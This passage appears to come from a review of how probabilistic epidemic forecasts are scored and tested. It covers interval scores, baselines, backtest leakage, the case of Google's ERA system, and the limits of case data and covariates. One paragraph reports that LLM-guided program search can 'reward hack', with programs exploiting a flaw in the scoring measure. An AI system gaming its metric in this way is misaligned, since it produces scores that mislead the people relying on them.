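Coverage, the share of later counts that fell inside the intervals, is easier to understand than the WIS. If 95 percent intervals contain only 60 percent of the counts, the forecaster was overconfident. But high coverage alone is weak evidence that a forecast is informative. A forecaster could get exactly 95 percent coverage by giving an interval from zero to a billion in 19 weeks out of 20 and an interval that is certain to miss in the other week.

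*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* scored forecasts of weekly deaths in American states from 28 models, and interval coverage sometimes disagreed with the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. The 95 percent intervals from USC-SI_kJalpha were far too narrow and contained only 52 percent of the counts, but its medians were fairly accurate and its WIS relative to the baseline was 0.75. Coverage for epiforecasts-ensemble1 was 87 percent, but its relative WIS was above 3 and its medians were on average 2.7 times as far off as the baseline's. Someone who needs a best guess would prefer USC-SI_kJalpha, but a hospital preparing for a bad week shouldn't rely on its intervals.

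Estimating coverage also requires many forecasts. Even if a forecaster's 95 percent intervals are perfectly calibrated, there is about an 8 percent chance that three or more out of 20 independent intervals will miss.

### Why the score needs a baseline

A WIS of 86.7 can only be judged against the score of another forecast of the same count. The FluSight ensemble's total WIS rose from 197,834 in the 2023–24 influenza season to 554,066 in the next, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. The ensemble may have got worse, but a larger epidemic would also have raised the total. Dividing the ensemble's score by that of a persistence baseline for the same season removes much of this effect, because a larger epidemic raises both scores. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) still uses such a baseline.

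Studies use different baselines, so their relative scores are not directly comparable. *EpiFlow* compares its models with an autoregression. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compares ensembles with the ensemble FluSight already uses. A relative WIS of 0.95 may be a real achievement against a strong ensemble, but against a persistence baseline it is a small improvement on having no model.

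A team that skips the difficult weeks will have a lower average error, so scorers often compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both models made. For each pair, they divide one model's average score by the other's. A model's relative score is the geometric mean of its ratios with all the models, usually rescaled so that the baseline gets 1.

### Large places, peaks and logarithms

Average WIS depends mostly on large places and on weeks near the peak, because errors there involve more cases. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, measured this effect in forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For cases two weeks ahead, the Hub ensemble's WIS was roughly proportional to the predicted count raised to the power 0.88. A country with ten times as many cases therefore added about 7.5 times as much to the total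 score.

Bracher and colleagues think large places should count for more in a forecast's score. They consider forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. But if the score uses absolute errors, a model can miss the start of every wave with little penalty, because counts are still low then.

Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of both the forecast and the count before scoring them. The error then measures how well the forecaster predicted growth. If the latest count is y_0 and cases grow at an average rate r for t days, the later count is y_0·e^(rt). A forecaster who expected the rate r′ has an error on the log scale of

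|ln(y_0·e^(r′t)) − ln(y_0·e^(rt))| = t × |r′ − r|.

Suppose the count after 28 days is 1,000. A daily growth rate 0.02 too low gives a forecast of 571, and one 0.02 too high gives 1,751. These forecasts miss by 429 and 751 cases, even though the growth rate is off by the same amount in each. On the natural log scale, both errors are 0.56.

Bosse and colleagues scored seven models' forecasts for 32 European countries, made between March 2021 and December 2022, on both the ordinary and log scales. On the ordinary scale, models scored worst when they predicted further growth after a peak. The log scale penalized that mistake less and penalized missing the start of a rise more. The models' ranking for any single forecast stayed much the same, but their average ranking changed noticeably because the log scale gave more weight to different weeks and countries. The Hub's ensemble came first on both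 scales. The persistence baseline did worse on the log scale, partly because its intervals often reached zero, which makes them very wide in relative terms.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count and forecast. With 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average, so this number too should be chosen before seeing the scores. The logarithms should be taken before computing the WIS, because taking the logarithm of the finished WIS makes it improper and favours overconfident forecasts.

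I would report scores on both scales, since a hospital cares about the number of beds, while an epidemiologist may care more about whether a model can detect a new wave.

### Horizons and phases

Errors usually grow with the horizon. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found this for the ensemble and most of the models in it. Longer horizons therefore weigh more heavily in an average score, which can hide a model's good performance at short horizons. Suppose the baseline's average WIS is 20 at one week and 80 at four weeks, and a model scores 14 and 88. Averaged over both horizons, the model's relative WIS is 1.02, so it looks slightly worse than the baseline. Scoring each horizon separately shows that its error is 30 percent lower than the baseline's at one week and 10 percent higher at four.

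An average can also hide failures in particular phases of an epidemic. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts and used estimated reproduction numbers to divide the epidemic into phases. In the growth phases of three large waves, coverage of the 95 percent intervals fell below 50 percent. For example, if intervals contain 98 percent of counts in 40 calm weeks and 48 percent in 10 weeks of growth, overall coverage is still 88 percent. Most readers would consider that acceptable, even though the forecasts failed when hospitals most needed them.

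Separate scores for the growth, peak and decline phases show where a model fails, but they shouldn't be the only basis for choosing the best model, because nobody knows for certain at the time of the forecast which phase comes next. If only weeks of growth counted, a model that always predicted steep growth could rank first.

### Many forecasts of one wave

A team that forecasts four horizons for 50 states over 20 weeks makes 4,000 forecasts. They are not 4,000 independent tests. Each week's count is the outcome of up to four forecasts, made one to four weeks earlier, and a new variant can make the forecasts for every state too low at once. If n forecast errors have an average correlation of c, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

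n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent errors. With n = 4,000 and c = 0.1, that is about 10.

Plank and colleagues plotted only every fourth round of their 28-day forecasts for New Zealand, so that the forecast periods did not overlap. This avoids counting the same days repeatedly, but all the forecasts still come from one winter. Ahmed recommends another remedy, the block bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly draws random blocks of several consecutive months from the record, keeping all the series for the same date together, and recalculates the difference between two models each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. With only one wave in the record, though, resampling cannot show how the models would do in the next.

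### Close fits and lucky forecasts

As the AIDS projection showed, a close fit to past counts is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* (2014) compares three models of measles. The most complicated model fitted the second quarter of 2002 best. But when the analysts refitted each model every week, using only earlier data, the simplest had the best average score for the following week. Its lead over the most complicated model was too small to be conclusive, but that model's closer fit had given it no clear advantage in prediction.

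Testing a model on held-back past data helps, but *What to know before forecasting the flu* (Chakraborty, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is no substitute for real forecasts. Researchers who already have the whole season's data can keep adjusting a model until it passes the test. They can't do this with a forecast time-stamped before the event.

One successful forecast is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If 32 people guess at random whether cases will rise or fall in each of five weeks, on average one of them will be right every time. Each of the 28 models of COVID-19 deaths had the best score for at least one combination of state, week and horizon. Some overconfident models were often among the best and often among the worst, because their narrow intervals scored very well when they happened to contain the actual number of deaths and poorly when they didn't. The ensemble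 made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75 percent of the time.

### Scenario projections whose conditions did not hold

When a scenario projection misses, later counts alone are not enough to tell whether the error came from its assumed conditions or its model. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* tried to separate the two for 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertain factor, such as high or low vaccination, with two about another.

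The researchers first checked whether the real value fell between the two assumptions. For example, if one scenario assumed that 70 percent of people would take a vaccine and the other assumed 80 percent, a true share of 75 percent counted as a success. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 pairs, and 14 of those succeeded. They could not check assumptions about restrictions such as mask rules, which may have mattered a great deal.

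The researchers next looked for the weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to reality. They dropped every week after an unexpected variant came to cause at least half of infections, which happened on average 22 weeks into a projection. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario, or sometimes two, whose assumptions were closest to the real figures for vaccination and variants. This left about 31 percent of all combinations of scenario and week.

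In these weeks, the ensemble's projections of cases had 46 percent less error than a persistence baseline. Its 95 percent intervals contained about 79 percent of the later counts. The projections had 48 percent more error than forecasts made four weeks ahead, but those forecasts could use much newer data for most of the period.

This method favours the projections somewhat, because the researchers picked the closest scenario afterwards, while a forecaster gets only one attempt. They also found that the scenario with the most realistic conditions did not always give the best projection. If the models were sound and the selection was right, the selected weeks should have scored better than the rest, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other cases, errors in the assumptions and errors in the models may have partly cancelled out.

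In two rounds in 2021, the assumptions about how easily the Delta variant would spread were realistic, but the projections still missed the timing and size of its wave. The researchers suggest that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer.

A better test would be to rerun the old models with the conditions that actually occurred. Any remaining error would come from the model or from conditions it left out. The modellers would have to keep everything else the same, because otherwise they could improve the result using what they had since learned.

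Later case counts would not fully test a projection meant to compare policies. One round of projections examined what would happen with and without vaccination of children. Its value to officials depended on the difference between the two scenarios, but the counts could show the result of only one.

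## Backtests that use figures not yet available

Researchers usually test a new forecasting model on a period that is already over. In such a backtest, the model receives data up to some past date, "forecasts" the following weeks, and then repeats this for the next date. A backtest can cover a whole season in hours, but it is fair only if the model uses only information that a forecaster could have had on each forecast date. Statisticians call a breach of this rule "information leakage."

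A backtest can use figures that were not yet available even if the researcher hides every later week. Suppose someone downloads hospital admissions in May, cuts the series off at 10 January and uses a model to forecast the week after. The count for 10 January in that file includes months of corrections, while a forecaster working in January had only the first published figure.

Even the simplest method, the persistence baseline, benefits from figures that were not yet available. It forecasts that the latest count will continue. Suppose a state had 100 admissions in the latest week and 120 in the next. The backtest starts from 100, but a live forecaster has to start from the count the state first published, which may differ.

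| First published count for the latest week | Error of the live forecast | Error in the backtest | Backtest error divided by live error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 21 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 90 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 45 | 20 | 0.44 |

The live forecast and the backtest use the same method, so the difference in their errors comes entirely from the data. Corrected counts are a better guide to the following weeks on average, but not every time. If the state had first published 110 and later cut the figure to 100, the live forecast would have missed by 10 and the backtest by 20.

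Leakage also makes forecasts look more certain than they should, because a model given only corrected counts can produce narrow intervals that still contain most of the outcomes.

### Google's backtest on the 2024/25 season

A prominent claim about computer-written forecasting models relied on a backtest of this kind. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presented Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). *Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, according to *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026).

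ERA uses a large language model to write a program for a given task, then runs the program and scores the result. The model then tries to improve the code. A procedure called tree search chooses which earlier program to rewrite next. It favours programs with good scores but sometimes picks one it has rarely tried, so it can switch to a different program when successive rewrites stop raising the score.

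For COVID-19, ERA was tested on the CDC's Forecast Hub task, in which teams predict new hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. At each step through the 2024/25 season, ERA searched through 2,000 programs for one that did well on the previous six weeks, then used it to forecast the following weeks. Its average error, measured by WIS, was 25.9, 11 percent lower than the Hub ensemble's 29.1.

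The teams behind the ensemble submitted their forecasts during the season, using the figures published at the time. ERA's programs used the series as it stood on 1 May 2025 for every forecast date. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that this meant "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast," but they don't estimate how large the effect was.

One referee raised a different concern, that in some periods a model can score very well just by predicting a low, constant number with narrow intervals, and asked for plots of the forecasts (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Aygün and colleagues added the plots and concluded that the better scores came from greater accuracy rather than statistical artifacts. But such plots can't rule out leakage, because a forecast that starts from a corrected count just looks more accurate.

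### Sorting the forecasts by revision

In August 2026 Bracher and Funk checked whether ERA's advantage depended on revisions. They sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last data point before the forecast later changed. Where it changed by at most 1 percent, ERA's relative WIS was 1.00, matching the ensemble. Where it changed by more than 25 percent, ERA's relative WIS was 0.69. Nine combinations, fewer than 1 percent of the total, accounted for 20 percent of ERA's gain.

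ERA had a large advantage over the live teams where its starting point was much better than theirs, but no advantage where the figures hardly changed and the starting points were almost the same. A better forecasting method should have done better there too. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains the gain.

The effect is in the direction one would expect from the example with 100 admissions, but revisions weren't assigned to states at random, so the comparison can't rule out causes other than leakage. Large revisions may be more common around holidays or in states with slow reporting, and ERA could have been especially good at forecasting those cases. Its skill would then have had to disappear just where it had no extra information, so leakage is a much simpler explanation.

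A relative WIS of 1.00 against an ensemble of expert teams is still respectable. But even this comparison may slightly overstate ERA's performance, because the last data point can be stable while earlier ones have changed.

The same problem affects another of ERA's results. Aygün and colleagues gave the system short public descriptions of eight models that teams had submitted to the Hub and had it write its own versions. Six of the eight versions scored better than the originals. But the originals had run on the figures available at the time, while ERA's versions ran on the data from 1 May. Better code may explain some of the improvement, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of better data.

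### The live test in 2025/26

Google also entered ERA in the CDC's live forecasting projects, where no one had access to later data revisions. Google Research (2026) reports that the company began submitting weekly influenza forecasts in November 2025 and later joined the projects for COVID-19 and RSV. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among that week's contributors.

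Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, combined several machine-written models for each disease into an ensemble. They report that it "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's ensembles during the season. By late April, Google's forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. For RSV, the system had little past data to learn from and there was no public leaderboard, but Google Research says its internal analyses showed similarly strong results.

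Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the two leader boards, consults for Google's project and co-wrote the study. These overlapping roles are a reason to want an independent check, which should be possible. For example, CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) explains that a public repository stores the submitted RSV forecasts, so anyone can score them.

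The choice of score may also have helped. Google Research's rankings use the WIS on a logarithmic scale, which gives small states and quiet weeks more weight than the ordinary WIS. Martinson and colleagues found that a log-scale measure worked better as the target for their search because it prevented "reward hacking", in which programs improve their score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. A system built to do well on a log scale has some advantage in a ranking that uses one, so its lead might be smaller on the ordinary scale.

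The live results are consistent with Bracher and Funk's re-analysis, which shows that the backtest was poor evidence of an advantage over the ensemble in 2024/25, not that the system forecasts badly. The live test also involved a different season and a different system. In the backtest, ERA used one selected program at a time, while the live entry averaged several quite different ones. If single programs could roughly equal the CDC's ensemble on similar data, a combination of them might well do slightly better.

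Martinson and colleagues posted their study three months before the re-analysis, so the live test isn't a reply to it. The live test also can't support the figure of 25.9, because that would require rerunning the old programs on the data that were available each week.

A model can also do better live than in a backtest. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) compared forecasting total hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV directly with adding up separate forecasts for each disease. The direct model had a more consistent advantage in the live test than in the backtest, especially at longer horizons. But the two tests covered different periods, and some periods are easier to forecast than others. A gap between live and backtest scores therefore doesn't by itself show that the backtest used figures not yet available.

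### Tuning on the test season

A backtest can leak information even if the counts never change. This happens most often when a researcher adjusts a model until it does well on the season used to test it. Suppose the researcher tries 40 equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each version's score by about 5 percent. The best of the 40 will look about 11 percent better than it is. In the next season, it will on average do no better than the others.

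ERA tries far more than 40 programs, so the risk of choosing one that was merely lucky is serious. Aygün and colleagues sensibly had the system choose each program by its score on six earlier weeks, and reported only its score on later weeks. This doesn't protect against revisions, because the counts for the earlier weeks had been corrected too. A search on corrected counts may also favour programs that rely heavily on the latest figure, which would be risky in live use.

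In a second part of the study, Aygün and colleagues compared more than 30 forecasting strategies, including 26 hybrids of existing methods. Fourteen of the strategies beat the CDC ensemble. This comparison is more exposed to luck, because each strategy's 624 forecasts were all made on three dates in successive weeks of April 2025.

The referee who had asked for plots also asked whether earlier data had pointed to the eventual winner, and they largely had. Aygün and colleagues report that the best strategy in April had come second in the six weeks before, with a WIS of 11.63 compared with 12.85 for the CDC ensemble. The system that had won over the whole season scored 14.39 on the same three dates, 12 percent worse than the ensemble.

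That reversal is consistent with leakage, since the newest April figures had gone through only a few weeks of corrections by 1 May. But three weeks are too few to establish leakage, and the system may just have forecast poorly that month.

### Scaling with future values

Forecasters often rescale their data so that a model can learn from large and small places together. Dividing each state's admissions by the season's highest count reveals the size of the peak to the model. Suppose two states both have 200 admissions in December, but one will peak at 1,000 and the other at 250. After scaling, the first state's count is 0.2 and the second's is 0.8. A model can easily learn that admissions in a state at 0.2 will still rise a lot.

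In a live forecast, nobody knows the series' maximum yet, so the model doesn't have this information. A backtest can avoid the problem by scaling each series using only values available on the forecast date. The same problem and solution apply to averages over a whole season.

Smoothing can cause a similar leak. A seven-day average centred on Wednesday includes the counts for Thursday, Friday and Saturday. If a backtest simulates a forecast made on Wednesday evening, its last smoothed value uses three days of counts that were not yet available. Filling a gap with the next recorded value has the same effect, so Ahmed allows gaps to be filled only from earlier values.

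### Models that may have seen the outcome

Some forecasting models have already been trained on large collections of time series before a researcher uses them. A backtest that gives such a model only the data available in January 2025 can still leak later figures, because the model's training data may include February. Ahmed points out that restoring the old inputs can't remove what the model learned in training.

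Leakage of test data into pretrained models has already affected GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark that tests general forecasting methods on 28 datasets, only some of them related to health. In August 2025 its organisers changed their definition of a "zero-shot" model, meaning one that forecasts a series without having trained on it. Aygün and colleagues say the organisers did so because the leakage was widespread. ERA's entry did not use the large training collection involved.

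Using a language model to write the forecasting code can cause a related problem. If the model was trained after the season, its training data may include reports that the winter wave came late or stayed small, which could influence the code it writes. Aygün and colleagues ran a smaller search on an influenza task with five language models. The best score was 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, where lower is better. The newer model may simply write better code, but if its training data included reports about the weeks being forecast, some of the improvement could come from those reports.

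A cautious researcher can test a pretrained model only on dates after its training ended. For a recent model, that may leave just a few months of data, and developers don't always say exactly what they trained it on.

### Archived vintages and rolling forecast dates

The direct way to prevent leaks from revisions is to keep every published version of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2021) describes an archive that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for this purpose. The archive records when each figure was issued, so a user can request a series as it stood on a given day. Economists have a similar archive, ALFRED, for figures such as employment.

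With an archive, a researcher can run a backtest on rolling forecast dates. The model makes its 10 January forecast from the vintage of 10 January, its 17 January forecast from the next vintage, and so on through the season.

Even when a backtest forecasts from the figures available at the time, its forecasts can still be wrong if the model was trained on corrected data. Suppose the first figure for each week usually includes 80 percent of the final count, and admissions are steady at 100 a week. Every count in the corrected series is 100, so the model learns to repeat the latest value. When it receives a first figure of 80, it forecasts 80 for next week. If it had been trained on first figures paired with the next week's final counts, it would have learned to multiply by 1.25 and forecast 100.

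Ahmed therefore rebuilds each training example as it would have looked on its own forecast date, and uses the later outcome for training only once it has been published. If final counts take 40 days to arrive, for example, a model trained on 1 February can use final counts only up to 23 December. Ahmed also recommends fixing all settings before the last test period begins. So far Ahmed has tested the design only on artificial data, so its benefit for real forecasts is unknown.

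Archives have gaps because many health agencies overwrite old figures. New Zealand, for example, had no earlier versions of its respiratory data when Plank and colleagues started work in 2025. The first version in an archive may not be the first one published, because a series can be added after several revisions. The archive may also have recorded a figure a day or more after its release, or given it the wrong date. Using archived figures also doesn't prevent the outcome from influencing a backtest through the model's tuning or training.

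### Forecasts submitted before the event

Submitting a forecast before the event prevents all of these leaks, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. This works only if an independent platform records when the forecast arrived and the team can't change it later. Ahmed suggests publishing a digital fingerprint of each forecast, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Forecast Hubs get much the same protection by collecting submissions by a weekly deadline.

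Live tests are slow, though, because a team gets only one influenza season a year. It is also hard to learn from them why a model did well, because teams often change their models during a season and nobody can rerun the season with one part of the system removed. Martinson and colleagues had to use past data to find out what the log-scale measure contributed.

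## What the case series leaves out

A forecast made on time and from the right data vintage can still fail badly, because a case series doesn't record why cases rose or fell. Testing is the simplest missing cause. Leaving reporting delays aside, reported cases are the product of ascertainment and infections:

C_t = ρ_t × I_t.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add up:

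growth rate of reports = growth rate of ascertainment + growth rate of infections.

The counts contain only the total on the left. Any split between the two terms on the right fits them equally well.

### More infections or more tests

Suppose infections stay at 1,000 a day while a city opens new test sites, and the share of infections that are reported rises from 10 to 20 percent over 14 days. Reports double from 100 to 200 a day. A forecaster who assumes they will keep doubling every 14 days predicts 800 a day four weeks later. If testing then holds steady, reports will stay at 200 a day.

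For the forecast to come true, the city would have to find 80 percent of all infections. Five days later, the forecast would exceed the total number of infections. Yet if the share of infections it found rose by the same percentage every day, an exponential curve would fit the 14 days of counts perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

Changes in testing can also hide growth. If infections double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day while the share detected by overloaded laboratories falls from 20 to 10 percent, reported cases stay at 200 a day. When detection is poor, as in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, both kinds of error can be large.

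The number of tests helps show whether a rise in cases comes from more testing or more infections. Suppose health workers test people at random and find 100 infections in 1,000 tests. If the next round has 2,000 tests and 10 percent are still positive, the count rises to 200 because of the extra testing. If it has 1,000 tests and 20 percent are positive, the count also rises to 200, but because more people are infected.

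Testing is rarely random. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021), in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, explain that most agencies combine tests of people with symptoms, contacts of known cases and healthy people in screening programmes. The first two groups test positive much more often than the general population. If a large employer starts to screen its staff, the share of positive tests can fall while infections stay the same. Very few agencies record why each person took a test, and without that record nobody can correct for this later.

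Hospital admissions depend less on who decides to get tested, but they have other problems. Some patients come in for another reason and happen to test positive, and their number varies with age and over time. Many hospitals also treat people from other areas. Pittsburgh's hospitals, for example, are in a county of 1.2 million people but serve a region of more than 4 million.

### Changes that give no warning in the counts

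Even with perfect testing, past counts would say little about several things that determine how many people will catch the disease next.

Growing immunity slows an epidemic, but case counts don't show how many people are immune. If R starts at 1.5 and people mix evenly, R falls to 1 when a third of the population is immune. In a city of a million people with no earlier immunity, that happens after about 33,000 reported cases if 10 percent of infections are counted, and after about 133,000 if 40 percent are. After 30,000 reported cases, the epidemic could therefore be close to its peak or less than a quarter of the way there. Vaccination can bring the peak forward, and fading immunity can start a new wave.

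Behaviour and policy can change overnight. Suppose reports lag infections by ten days and both are growing by 5 percent a day. If everyone stays at home from today, infections may start to fall tomorrow, but reports will keep rising for ten days, by about 63 percent. During that time the counts look the same as if nobody had changed anything. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani write that almost ten years of American forecasting exercises concentrated on the pathogen and gave changes in behaviour a secondary role, if any. Public data rarely measure how well people follow official advice, and trust in the government is even harder to measure.

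A new variant can grow unnoticed while total cases fall. In this example, an old variant shrinks by 0.03 a day and a new one grows by 0.10 a day. The last column extrapolates the decline in total cases between day −14 and day 0.

| Day | Old variant | New variant | All cases | Forecast from all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 1,522 | 5 | 1,527 | |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | |
| 14 | 657 | 81 | 738 | 681 |
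| 28 | 432 | 329 | 761 | 455 |
| 42 | 284 | 1,334 | 1,617 | 304 |

On day 0, 2 percent of cases come from the new variant, and the total is falling almost exactly as it would without the variant. The forecast is off by 8 percent after two weeks and by a factor of more than five after six weeks. Genetic sequencing could have revealed the variant on day 0 if the results had arrived in time.

Seasonal patterns are easier to learn from past counts, provided that the counts cover several years, which they can't for a new disease. Hand, foot and mouth disease, which mostly affects young children, often has a main peak in late spring or early summer and a smaller one in early autumn. But Chae, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* that school openings and closings can abruptly change children's contacts.

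Contact networks matter most when a few people have far more contacts than everyone else. Simulations based on a British survey imply that about 1 percent of men who have sex with men have more than 100 partners in a year (Green, Overton and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*). People with many partners are more likely to catch a sexually transmitted infection, and they pass it to more people if they do. If partners meet at random, R is therefore roughly proportional to the average of the squared number of partners, counting only people who can still catch the disease.

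Suppose 99 percent of a group have two partners each and 1 percent have 100. The average squared number of partners is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 104. Once half of the people with 100 partners are immune and no longer count toward it, the average drops to about 54. R, which is proportional to this average, falls by almost half, although only 0.5 percent of the group is immune. If everyone had the same number of partners, the same amount of immunity would lower R by only 0.5 percent. Early case counts could be the same in both groups.

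### When people respond to the forecast

A published forecast can itself change what happens. Suppose a city would have 800 cases next month if nobody reacted, and every 100 cases in the forecast lead people to prevent 50. The number of cases is then

y = 800 − 0.5 × f,

where f is the forecast. A forecast of 800 leads to 400 cases, so it looks twice too high. A forecast of 533 would come true, but to find that number the forecaster would need to know how strongly people respond, and the case series can't supply this before the forecast is out.

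A forecast can also increase later case counts. Officials may reopen too early because of an optimistic forecast, which causes more cases than predicted. If a surge is forecast, more people may get tested, so a larger share of infections is reported and the predicted surge in reports partly comes true.

Forecast scores don't distinguish a warning that people heeded from one that was wrong. *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* (Brand, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2023) suggests that health warnings may have changed behaviour enough to reduce transmission in the British epidemic of 2022. But nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed without the warnings. This matters less for forecasts of next week's reported cases, because most of the infections behind them have already happened by the time anyone reads the forecast.

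### Five extra indicators for COVID-19

The obvious remedy is to add covariates. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested how much this helps. They began with an autoregression that uses only past case rates. If Y_t is a region's average daily case rate over the week up to day t, the forecast for a days later is

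α + β_0·Y_t + β_1·Y_(t−7) + β_2·Y_(t−14).

They fitted this formula separately for the median and for the ends of each prediction interval. A second version added the same three terms for a covariate X (its latest value and its values one and two weeks earlier), so any difference between the two versions' scores came from the covariate.

They tried five covariates one at a time. Three came from insurance claims for doctors' visits. Two of these measured the share of visits for COVID-like symptoms, each in a separate set of claims, and the third measured the share with a confirmed COVID-19 diagnosis. The fourth covariate was the share of people in a Facebook survey who knew someone ill in their community, and the fifth was the number of Google searches about loss of smell or taste. In principle, each could rise before a positive test entered the official count.

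The test covered 306 American hospital regions from June to December 2020, with forecasts 7 to 21 days ahead. McDonald and colleagues refitted the models for each forecast date, using the latest 21 days of data and, with one exception, only figures available on that date.

The case-only model beat a persistence baseline at every horizon. Adding indicators generally improved it, but even the best model had only about 20 percent less error than the baseline, and this advantage shrank to about 10 percent at the longest horizons. The confirmed-diagnosis claims and one set of symptom claims helped most at short horizons, and the survey helped most at long ones. When the researchers replaced the indicators with random noise, the gains essentially disappeared, so the indicators contained useful information. The benefit was less clear for whole states, where case rates are less noisy.

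The indicators helped mostly when cases were flat or falling. When cases had risen by at least a quarter in a week, all the models' forecasts became less accurate, and adding either set of symptom claims often made them less accurate than using no indicator. Only the Google searches improved forecasts on average during these upswings.

That result needs some caution because McDonald and colleagues made an exception for the Google data to the rule of using only figures available at the time. Google didn't start publishing the data until September 2020, and for the rest of the year they arrived at least a week late, but the researchers used the final values as if they had been available immediately. They reasonably argue that Google could have published faster, but no forecaster had the data that quickly in 2020. The search data also covered only about a third of the regions on average, and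 the researchers filled the gaps with zeros.

Case counts can also add little as a covariate for forecasting another series, such as hospital admissions. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that in California and Massachusetts, trends in cases were only slightly ahead of trends in hospitalisations. Adding recent cases did not consistently improve any model in the study. A covariate is useful only if it contains information that the past values of the forecast series lack.

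### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a covariate producing inaccurate estimates. It used Google searches to predict the CDC's figures on how many Americans were currently seeing a doctor for influenza-like illness, before those figures came out. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the system's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the CDC's older figures predicted current influenza better than the search data did. The official figures arrived late, but influenza usually changes slowly enough for them to be a good guide. Google's engineers had left earlier CDC reports out of the model and used search data instead, whereas McDonald and colleagues kept the official series and added to it.

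A follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, reported that the errors also followed a pattern. They varied with the season, and an error in one week tended to be followed by a similar error the next. Comparing the model's earlier estimates with the CDC reports could therefore have corrected part of the error. Google had already overestimated influenza in the 2011–12 season, a year before the headlines.

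Still, when Lazer and colleagues combined the searches with lagged CDC data and kept recalibrating the result, the combined estimates were substantially more accurate than those from either source alone.

### Why extra data disappoint

A covariate's future values are usually unknown. If doctors' visits run one week ahead of cases, this week's visits can help predict next week's cases. For a forecast three weeks ahead, the forecaster would need the visits two weeks from now. McDonald and colleagues avoided forecasting the indicators by fitting a separate formula for each horizon, but each formula could still use only the data available when the forecast was made. This is probably one reason the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

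*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can help to know the future values of related variables. Its general forecasting model predicted the flow of German rivers over a year. Using past flow alone, the model had a median score of 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.68 when the model also received rainfall, sunlight and temperature for the year it was predicting, but a live forecaster would have to forecast that weather first.

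Epidemic forecasters know only a few influences on transmission in advance, mainly holidays and school terms. Chae and colleagues used them to forecast hand, foot and mouth disease. In their system, a language model scores each week from −1 (likely to suppress transmission) to 1 (likely to promote it), using school calendars, weather summaries and official bulletins. A second step combines the score with past cases to forecast the next week. In Hong Kong and the Chinese city of Lishui, the system's accuracy was competitive with that of standard models, including general pretrained ones. Its 90 percent intervals contained between 85 and 100 percent of the later counts. These results are respectable, but they do not clearly show that the extra context made the forecasts more accurate.

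Covariate values are also revised after publication. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report that for many indicators based on COVID-19 insurance claims, the first figure typically differed from the final one by more than 10 percent, and the figures usually took about 30 days to come within 5 percent of their final values. These revisions can change which indicator looks best. In tests by McDonald and colleagues, the two sets of symptom claims did about equally well with final data, but with the data available at the time, the set with larger revisions gave almost no improvement over cases alone. Overall, using final data made the results look up to 10 percent better.

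The link between a covariate and cases can drift, too. Suppose a model is fitted when there are 50 influenza searches for each patient who sees a doctor. If alarming news doubles the searches per patient to 100, the model will estimate twice as many patients as there are. Google's search data probably drifted partly because the company changed its search algorithm. Refitting the model on recent weeks, as McDonald and colleagues did, lets it adapt, but a short window gives noisier estimates.

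The link between insurance claims and cases also varies by region. An insurer may cover most patients in one region and few in another, so the same number of claims can represent different numbers of patients. McDonald and colleagues fitted one formula to all regions and think that allowing for local differences would have improved the results.

### Building the contact network into the model

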